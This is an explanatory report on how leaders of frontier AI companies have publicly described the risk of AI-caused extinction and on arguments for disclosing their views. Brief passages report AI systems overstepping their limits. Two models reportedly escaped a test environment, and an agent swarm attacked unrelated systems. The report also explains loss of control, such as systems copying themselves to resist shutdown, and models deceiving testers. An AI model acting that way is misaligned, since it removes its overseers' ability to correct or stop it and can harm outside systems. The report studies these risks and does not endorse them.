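# Public disclosure of AI leaders' views on catastrophic risk and humanity's future

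## The questions put to AI leaders, and how they arose

Some leaders of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly that the technology they are building could lead to human extinction. Such statements leave open how likely the speakers think extinction is, whether they want humans to survive and stay in charge, and what their companies will do about the danger. These questions are about a decade old. They reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off a week of warnings, alarm in Congress and calls from chief executives for slower development.

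A *frontier AI company* develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. No official list exists, but the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the US think tank Future of Life Institute, gives a fair idea of which companies qualify. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

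*AI leaders* are the founders, chief executives and other senior decision-makers of these companies. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, and Elon Musk heads SpaceXAI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, stepped down as its chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He became the laboratory's chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*). The term "AI leaders" excludes staff researchers here, although some of the starkest public warnings have come from them.

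### Forecast, preference and commitment

An interviewer can ask a leader for a forecast, a preference or a commitment, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

A *forecast* is an estimate of what will happen. "How likely is AI to cause human extinction within ten years?" asks for a forecast, and a complete answer includes an event, a period and a probability. A *preference* is what the speaker wants to happen. "Should humanity survive and stay in charge?" asks for a preference. A *commitment* is a promise about what the organisation will do, such as letting outside inspectors watch how it trains its models.

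Suppose two chief executives both put the chance of human extinction at 10%. One regards extinction as the worst thing that could happen, while the other would accept it if intelligent machines carried civilisation on. A journalist who asked only for the number would miss this difference. A third executive might give the same number and dread the outcome, but still build as fast as possible, believing a less careful rival would otherwise get there first, so a journalist who knew both the forecast and the preference still couldn't tell what the company would do.

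Outsiders also need different evidence to check each kind of answer. They can compare a commitment with the company's conduct if they have enough access to see it. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to use the result. Because a preference is a state of mind, no later event shows whether the speaker reported it honestly.

### p(doom), extinction, loss of control and AI succession

*p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Speakers differ in which events they count and over what period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes "doom" as a catch-all that covers both people using AI to make biological weapons and AI systems escaping their developers' control.

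*Extinction* means that every human dies. A pandemic that killed nine people in ten would be an unprecedented catastrophe but not extinction, because the survivors could rebuild.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct AI systems or shut them down. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers its developers cannot reach and keep running after they try to switch it off. Loss of control might not kill anyone, though many researchers fear that it would. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) at OpenAI, distinguished losing control from people dying in a warning that Axios quoted. He expects that if people build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, without better alignment, they will permanently lose control of it. If that happens, he said, "most people could die". Both predictions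 are conditional, and omitting the conditions changes his claim.

*AI succession* is the replacement of humanity by AI as the dominant or only intelligent life. It could happen without violence, for example if machines took over the economy, government and science while the human population dwindled to nothing over some generations. A *successionist* accepts or welcomes such an outcome. Asking AI leaders about their preferences is therefore useful, because a person can expect humanity to end and not consider that doom.

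### From Altman's 2015 essay to the statement of May 2023

Altman wrote *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) while he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and before he co-founded OpenAI. In it he called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other threats were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high mortality rate, but that such a virus would probably leave some people alive, while superhuman AI might not. He ranked these dangers by how complete the destruction would be and gave no probability for any of them.

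That June, Altman was blunter on stage at a conference. He said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, reported this remark and Altman's comment in the same interview that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. The line about great companies sounds at least half a joke, so the remark is weak evidence of a considered forecast. The essay is better evidence, since Altman wrote it to persuade readers that they should be afraid.

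Eight years later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority worldwide, along with other dangers to whole societies like nuclear war and pandemics. The signatories included the heads of three leading companies, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis (then still chief executive of Google DeepMind). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed, as did OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott and two co-founders of xAI. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal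 contact.

The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice worries about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared them. A single sentence suited that purpose because people who disagreed about much else could sign it. For the same reason, readers can learn little from it about any one signatory's views. It sets no date and commits no company to anything. It also gives no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both honestly sign it.

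### September 2026

The alarm of September 2026 followed a summer of concern about AI. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from an isolated test environment shortly before the letter.

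On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Coxon named none of them, so readers had only his word for this. If he was right, public statements by AI leaders understate what those leaders believe.

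Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes his criticism as similarly limited. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but not fake, and he held that private companies should not decide alone to develop technology of this kind.

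Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His forecast concerned future systems, and he called the risk from existing models "low", a qualification that the Nairobi Law Monthly reported but much of the outcry omitted. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor noted.

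Congress reacted within days, though mostly with proposals. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, called for a special session on AI. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, gathered the other responses:

- Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative, promoted a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems.
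- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would soon introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee of both parties.

House Republican leaders showed no such urgency. They had four more days of session planned before the November elections, and the only related bill they meant to bring to the floor dealt with data centres. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. President Donald Trump said on 10 September that he was not worried about human extinction, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).

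The chief executives spoke on Saturday, 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. Two developments had convinced him. First, AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a much smaller catastrophe than the one Hubinger forecast.

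Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for others. The other two were proposals because they depended on rivals and governments.

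Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that day that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the details needed work but the direction was correct. Altman also said that OpenAI would admit external evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*), while the posts from Musk and Hassabis made no commitments for their companies.

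In a post that Berkowitz quoted, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they waited for the government to act, Sacks wrote, their appeal would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation to their own advantage. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic, which was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

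On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, citing the statements of 12 September as evidence of an illegal agreement among competitors. Huamani (2026) explained in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. New York City Council speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify on 5 October at a hearing with representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

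### Why familiar estimates shocked the public

Hubinger's figure was ordinary for his field. Hinton, Musk and Amodei had all given similar estimates for various disasters, some of them years earlier.

A sizeable minority of the public had also come to connect AI with human extinction, but few of them treated it as a pressing matter. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered US voters from late May and early June 2026. About 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, yet only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. The Existential Risk Observatory uses a stricter test. It asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century and counts those who mention AI unprompted. The share was 24% in one round, with a sample of 300, and 34% in a later one.

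In September, the warning came from current employees. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport said that former employees had made such claims before, and that the replies from Hubinger and Marks shocked him more than the resignation. Hubinger, whose job is to solve the problem of AI's dangers, said that experts did not have it under control, though a voter who suspects that AI is dangerous may assume they do.

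Researchers and the public also interpret a number like 10% differently. Axios explained that inside a laboratory it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To the public it sounds like a safety rating. Few people would board an aircraft if the manufacturer's head of safety gave the next generation of planes a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and admitted that the company did not know how to make them safe. That reaction is reasonable even if the number expresses uncertainty, because an engineer who does not know enough to rule out a one-in-ten chance of disaster has a good reason to ground the plane.

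Timing probably explains the rest of the attention Coxon's post received. It drew more than 150 million views within two days (Forlini 2026). Jan Leike's similar message on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg points to the backlash against data centres, which pollsters saw become majority opposition in February and March 2026. He argues that by September the public was ready to think badly of the industry. The dates are consistent with this explanation, but the summer's incidents with escaping agents could explain the attention equally well, and a single episode cannot separate the two causes. Lichtenberg also raises what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep meeting it. This can happen as easily with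 a true warning as with a false one, so Coxon's larger audience is no evidence that he was more right than Leike or Sharma.

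## Arguments for and against public disclosure

Since at least 2023, forum writers, academics, legislators and hunger strikers have pressed AI leaders to say more about catastrophic risk or to act on what they have already said. Most want a forecast or a commitment, and few have asked leaders directly whether they want humanity to survive.

### What people have asked for

*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 post on the internet forum LessWrong, points out that three companies were building AGI even though they called it a possible threat to human existence and did not know how to make it safe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Building it could be reasonable if a company believed, for example, that a more careless company or China would otherwise get there first. The post asks companies to state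 such beliefs openly. Each company would say that AGI could cause human extinction, explain which circumstances lead it to build AGI anyway, and promise to stop if those circumstances changed. Each company would also name "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would make it strongly consider stopping.

One reader suggested a less demanding version, in which each company would explain its views on the risk on a page of its website. The company would link to that page whenever it used a word like "catastrophe", so that people knew what it meant by the word. The reader would have accepted even an optimistic page, because it would expose a clear disagreement. Another reader wanted companies to say which of their motives were altruistic and which were personal, such as a chief executive's hope that AGI will bring immortality within his lifetime. This request comes closer than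 most to asking leaders about their preferences.

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), two founders of the AI start-up Conjecture, called on moral grounds for a norm of "publicly stating our true beliefs about grave matters". They meant the belief that a saner world would already have stopped AGI progress, and that without a stop there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. They wrote that many company leaders privately agree but keep quiet because saying so would hurt them in the AGI race. They also criticised AI safety researchers and funders who thought a halt was right but infeasible, and so publicly backed milder measures. They considered it lying to hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads people, even without saying anything false.

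Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants Anthropic to make a second filing, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm its products could do to everyone else. Anthropic's prospectus, which tells investors about the company before they buy shares, devotes 69,800 of its 240,000 words to risks. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus treats these risks only as possible costs to Anthropic. The new statement would report, for instance, who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. His examples are harms that have already happened, like a fraud algorithm wrongly flagging someone in the Netherlands. A company could publish all this without revealing anything about its leaders' p(doom).

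Hunger strikers have also asked for public statements. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, stopped eating outside Google DeepMind's London office. He asked Hassabis to state publicly that the company would halt development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same, according to his appeal in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*. Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in November 2026 and set eight conditions, any one of which would end it (TechSpot, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*, 2026). One was a warning on every Anthropic product headed "AI might kill everyone". The warning would have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gather resources or avoid shutdown, and how long researchers have discussed the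 risk of extinction. Pho (2026) reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that Callender was on his tenth day without food on 2 December.

Legislators and established campaign groups have mostly asked for action. In August 2026 Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling them to "stand by your words" and pause AI development. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They welcomed the companies' voluntary transparency but did not think it would be enough. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic demanded "a right to warn" the public, as Barrabi (2024) reported in *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*, but this concerned employees' freedom to speak rather than disclosure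 by their leaders.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) comes closest to calling for disclosure of leaders' views on human survival. It opposes a "race to replace" people and warns that "an influential fringe" advocates altering or replacing humanity. However, its supporters were stating their own preference, not asking the heads of frontier AI companies for theirs. A leader could meet almost any of the demands above without saying whether humans should stay in charge.

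### What builders owe the people they expose

When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in 2023, its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (quoted in Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). Similarly, a surgeon who thinks an operation has a one-in-ten chance of killing the patient has to say so, even if the estimate is rough. The analogy is imperfect because a patient can refuse the operation, while no individual can opt out of a catastrophe. Disclosure therefore doesn't let the public refuse the risk, but it gives people grounds to demand laws. Chakravorti's comparison with investors adds to the case, since people who stand to profit from Anthropic get a long account of the dangers and can decline to buy.

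Critics reply that disclosure would give the public a guess presented as a measurement. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and that no field has a track record of predicting one. Yet journalists who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly argues that the figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim.

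Critics are right that a numerical estimate carries more authority than the evidence behind it. But withholding it would leave the public with words like "serious" and "real", which hide as wide a range of views as the 2023 statement did. Leaders can instead give a wide range of probabilities and say that it rests on judgement. Their reasons matter more than the numbers, because outsiders can examine the reasons even when they cannot test the forecast.

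A leader could also refuse to guess. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, then head of the think tank RAND, how much risk AGI posed and how likely that was to matter soon. Matheny answered "I don't know" and recommended measures, such as third-party tests, that he thought would help either way. In replies to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, one person thought the answer misrepresented Matheny's beliefs, while another was disappointed by it but thought calling it a lie was a stretch. "I don't know" is a fair answer to a request for a number, but if Matheny had a view about which dangers were most plausible, he could have shared it without giving a number.

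### Choosing leaders without testing their loyalty

Knowing what AI leaders expect and want could help people make better decisions when boards appoint chief executives, engineers choose employers, and voters elect the people who regulate AI companies. Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, two founders of Axios, made a version of this argument in September 2026. They called the insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought members of Congress needed to know that AI's creators foresaw possible catastrophe.

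Officials in Washington may have heard a milder version until then. A contributor to the discussion of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* had talked to people working in or near AI policy while helping to evaluate a grant. The contributor had the impression that many of them worried most about AI taking over, but talked to officials about AI-designed biological weapons because that danger was easier to defend. They believed in both dangers, so they were not lying, but officials did not hear what their advisers feared most. This is one person's impression of advisers, but company leaders have the same reason to talk about the danger that is easier to defend.

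Asking about preferences creates a different problem, because such questions can become loyalty tests in which only one answer is acceptable and silence counts against the person asked. Leahy and Alfour came close to setting such a test. They named Christiano as "the loudest silence" and opposed his work on responsible scaling policies (company rules that tie further development to safeguards). They added that people who thought a saner world would stop AGI progress could easily prove them wrong by writing so publicly. Anyone who honestly doubted that a halt was wise had no way to pass. Boards would also learn little from such a test, because a successionist could easily recite the approved answer.

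Questioners can reduce this danger by asking separately what a leader believes about the risk and what policy the leader supports. A critic of the essay, comparing AI with climate change, argued that getting scientists to say publicly that the climate risk was real had helped, but that pressing them to say degrowth would solve it had done substantial harm. Another reader noted that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Similarly, a chief executive who would prefer a worldwide halt can honestly lobby for audits, provided that the executive doesn't conceal the preference.

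Open questions are also harder to answer with a slogan. A leader can answer "Are you on humanity's side?" with a simple yes, but "Would you count it as a catastrophe if humans died out peacefully and machines carried on?" invites an explanation. Even so, a board that can question its chief executive privately over several years will learn more about the executive's preferences than the public will from a prepared statement.

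### Whether candour helps rivals slow down

Several companies might keep racing even if each would prefer to slow down, because none of them knows that the others would slow down too. Public statements could break this deadlock. Trazzi told Business Insider that if enough leaders say they would stop, "then you get global coordination around a pause" (The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development*). Leahy and Alfour imagined respected research groups and funders speaking first, safety staff inside the companies echoing them, and leaders who agreed following. These people could then coordinate openly against whoever kept racing.

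Some public disclosure has already happened. Hendrycks described the 2023 statement as a "coming-out" for leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. More than 1,200 AI workers eventually signed the open letter of July 2026, including senior executives at competing companies, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*. After Coxon resigned that September, other people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI issued their own warnings, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected. Days later, the four leaders endorsed a slower pace, including Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

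The order of events fits the theory, but the leaders had other reasons to speak. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. He also noted that the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

Warnings can also speed up a race. Altman published his warning about superhuman AI in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI later the same year. Someone who thinks a dangerous technology is coming anyway has a reason to build it before a less careful rival does. Governments may reason the same way. Sanders quoted the head of the CIA calling AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", a description that could as easily persuade a state to acquire them as to ban them. Sacks and other opponents of a slowdown argued that it would let China catch up. Amodei partly agreed, writing that democracies could slow down only as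 much as their lead over authoritarian countries allowed.

Whether a warning speeds up the AI race probably depends on the reason for it. Building powerful AI first looks like protection to leaders who fear a rival will misuse it, but they have nothing to gain from winning if nobody can control it. *Letter to Heads of AI labs* (2025) tries to persuade leaders that nobody will be able to. It puts the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 25%, and the chance of extinction if that happens at 30%, for an overall risk of 7.5%. It also assumes that superintelligence, if built, has a 40% chance of letting the winner of the race become a permanent dictator, and that the reader has a one-in-three chance of being that winner. Combined with the 25% chance of superintelligence, that gives only 3.3%, so the leader is more than twice as likely to help bring about extinction as to end up ruling the world.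 The letter calls these figures guesswork and asks leaders to substitute their own, though its aim is to get them to quit the race, not to publish the result.

The pledge Trazzi asked for would not require Google DeepMind to stop alone, since it would apply only if every other major company agreed to stop too. But companies in several countries are unlikely to reach such an agreement without their governments, so Hassabis could easily have made the pledge expecting never to have to honour it.

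### Holding leaders to what they said

A public record lets people compare leaders' later conduct with their words. *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of dated quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, quotes Altman saying in June 2025 that OpenAI was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". When asked that October whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind's existence, he said "Yes". In his letter, Sanders similarly reminded OpenAI that it had promised to "halt further development" if its models' capabilities reached a "critical" threshold before strong safeguards were in place, and he declared that they had reached it.

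OpenAI's promise is more useful for this purpose than Altman's forecast because it specifies an action and a trigger. Someone who believes that superintelligence is the greatest threat can consistently build it if he also believes that others would build it worse. Such a position would be easier to test if companies published the reasons that *Labs should be explicit* called for. For example, a company that said it was racing only because China was close behind would have to slow down or find another reason if evidence showed that China had fallen far behind.

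Leaders who speak candidly also give their critics material to use against them. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti noted. Newport responded to Hubinger's estimate with a headline accusing Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public-relations blunder or calculated "fear marketing". A reader of the 2023 forum post predicted that if OpenAI announced a 10% chance that its AGI would kill over a billion people, while Meta went on calling such talk fearmongering, customers would leave OpenAI and regulators would pursue it first.

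There is little sign of the commercial penalty, and any loss of customers is less well documented than the legal exposure and public hostility. Another reader answered that Amodei had already given a figure of around 25% and Anthropic had not suffered significant losses. In the week of Hubinger's post, Axios still said Anthropic's coming share sale could value the company at $2 trillion. Candour sometimes also earns approval. The Future of Life Institute, a frequent critic of the industry, welcomed Anthropic's warning about AI self-improvement in June 2026.

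Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, disputes the charge that company leaders' warnings are fear marketing. He argues that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts share their concern. He cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Altman is a weak example of the first point because he wrote his 2015 essay only months before OpenAI launched, but the survey is good evidence that the worry did not originate as company marketing. A leader's motives can show a little about how far to trust the leader but nothing about whether AI is dangerous, as If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* argues.

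Companies would lose most of the advantage of staying silent if they all had to answer the same questions. One of the forum readers proposed that companies release their statements simultaneously, but suspected that antitrust law might prevent this. A government could require answers, within the constitutional limits on compelled speech. Without such an arrangement, each person who holds back makes it harder for the next to be honest, as a participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* observed. The same participant disliked the word "lying" and, after moving to Washington, became more sympathetic to people who have to work with government.

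### A minimal disclosure

A useful disclosure could fit on one page. Alongside a likelihood, which can be a range, it needs five things:

- The event. Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" could refer to mass death, extinction or a permanent loss of control. The leader should also say whether peaceful AI succession counts, which would bring out a difference in values without demanding an oath.
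- The time span. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade" and then restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030. If a writer examining the number closely can lose six years, other readers will too.
- The conditions. Leahy and Alfour wrote that there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying "if we don't" stop. One reader could not tell whether this meant failing to stop now or never stopping at all. Another thought that well-designed scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5%. A leader may need to give two estimates, one for the present course and one for a course with stronger rules.
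- The reasons, including why the company is building the technology despite the risk.
- What would change the leader's mind. This should be something that outsiders could observe, and it should cover evidence in both directions.

A chief executive might write, for example, that AI has a 5–15% chance of killing most people by the end of 2036 if companies keep improving their models at the present rate. The main reason would be that nobody can reliably tell when a highly capable model is deceiving its testers. The estimate would fall below 3% if independent evaluators learned to catch models that the company had secretly trained to deceive them, and rise above 20% if the evaluators kept failing as the models improved. Readers who thought the estimate absurd could then dispute whether that experiment measures the right thing, and those who found it plausible could ask the company to fund it.

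## What a stated probability of catastrophe means

A leader who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% is reporting a degree of belief. The leader thinks catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the red ball from a bag of one red ball and four white ones. Two well-informed people can give very different figures from the same evidence without either making an arithmetic error.

Hinton, who has put the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But stating a hunch as a probability commits the speaker to other claims. Someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction within five years can't consistently put the chance within ten years at 10%, since the longer period includes the shorter one. Outsiders can use rules like this to question a forecast they can't test,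 but only if the speaker has specified the event, the period and the conditions, which most AI leaders have not done.

### What the leaders have said

Of the four leaders who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, Amodei and Musk have given figures for the probability of catastrophe, while Altman and Hassabis have declined to.

Amodei's best-known estimate comes from an October 2023 podcast, transcribed in Obsolete's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*. He put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. He reached that range by combining the risks of a fault in the model itself, misuse by people or states, conflict that AI provokes among them, and a society that can't cope. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said at a conference in September 2025 that he hated the term p(doom),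 then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really, really well.

Musk told an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024 that there was a 10–20% chance of AI going bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) noted in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI* that he was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time. He gave his fullest answer in March 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him how real the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity was, and then asked over what period.

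A reporter asked Altman the same sort of question on Capitol Hill on 30 July 2026. Altman called the odds "very low" but would not give a number or even a range. He said that anyone who could give an exact figure must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future (TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026)). Hassabis dismissed precise percentages as "nonsense because no one knows", according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the chance is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be a guess.

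The table also includes answers from Google chief executive Sundar Pichai, Zuckerberg of Meta, and Legg of Google DeepMind. Answers without a number appear as "Qualitative".

| Leader and date | Words used | Event | Time span | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Oct 2023 | "between 10 to 25%" | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, not necessarily extinction | None given | None given | Obsolete |
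| Amodei, Sept 2025 | "25% chance" | Things going "really, really badly", not necessarily extinction | None given | None given | Axios |
| Musk, Oct 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI "goes bad" | None given | None given | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Musk, Feb 2025 | "only 20% chance" | Annihilation | None given | None given | ControlAI |
| Musk, Mar 2025 | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | Killer robots annihilating humanity | 5 to 10 years | None given | ControlAI |
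| Altman, July 2026 | "very low" (qualitative) | AI wiping out humanity | None given | None given | TMZ |
| Hassabis, Dec 2025 | "non-zero" (qualitative) | "Doom", undefined | None given | None given | TeamDay |
| Pichai, June 2025 | "pretty high" (qualitative) | "Doom", undefined | None given | Before humanity responds to the danger | ControlAI |
| Zuckerberg, Apr 2024 | Not "in the ballpark" (qualitative) | Existential risk | Systems in development over the next year | None given | Obsolete |
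| Legg, June 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of human-level AI | Someone builds human-level AI | ControlAI |

### Why nobody can compare the figures as they stand

Musk's answers show how much a stated probability of catastrophe depends on which event it refers to. In July 2026 he said he expects that humans will no longer be in control in ten years (The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026)). The interviewer also asked whether he still saw a 10–20% risk of killer robots destroying human civilisation, and he did not deny it, according to a Chinese report of the conversation, Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！马斯克：别按停止键 享受这段旅程* (2026). His p(doom) is therefore 10–20% if "doom" means annihilation, but it must be well above 50% if "doom" includes humans losing control, which he expects.

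Amodei's 25% can include disasters that most people would survive. He could consistently believe there is a 25% chance of disaster but only a 2% chance of extinction. So we can't tell from these answers whether Amodei or Musk considers extinction more likely than the other does.

Journalists often compare leaders' estimates anyway. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Amodei at 10–25%, Musk at 10–30% and Altman at ">0%" in a single column. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes Amodei's range as the probability that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* presented his 2025 answer as the chance of a "society-ending disaster". Amodei had described something broader in both of the answers that these articles draw on.

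Estimates that assume different conditions are as hard to compare as estimates of different events. Pichai called the underlying risk "pretty high" but was optimistic because he thought that if p(doom) were high, all of humanity would unite to prevent the disaster, so the danger would partly correct itself. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, worries about the opposite effect, and calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Whichever of them is right, a single unconditional figure has to include a guess about how people will react to the danger. Pichai's "pretty high" leaves that reaction out, so it is hard to compare with Musk's 20% even if both men meant extinction.

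Speakers also differ in how much they defer to other people's estimates. Hinton said in June 2024 that he personally put the existential threat above 50%, but didn't give that figure because others thought the risk was lower (ControlAI). His 10–20% figure may therefore be closer to an average of expert opinion than to his own view. A leader who shared Hinton's personal view but did not defer to others could give a number several times as high.

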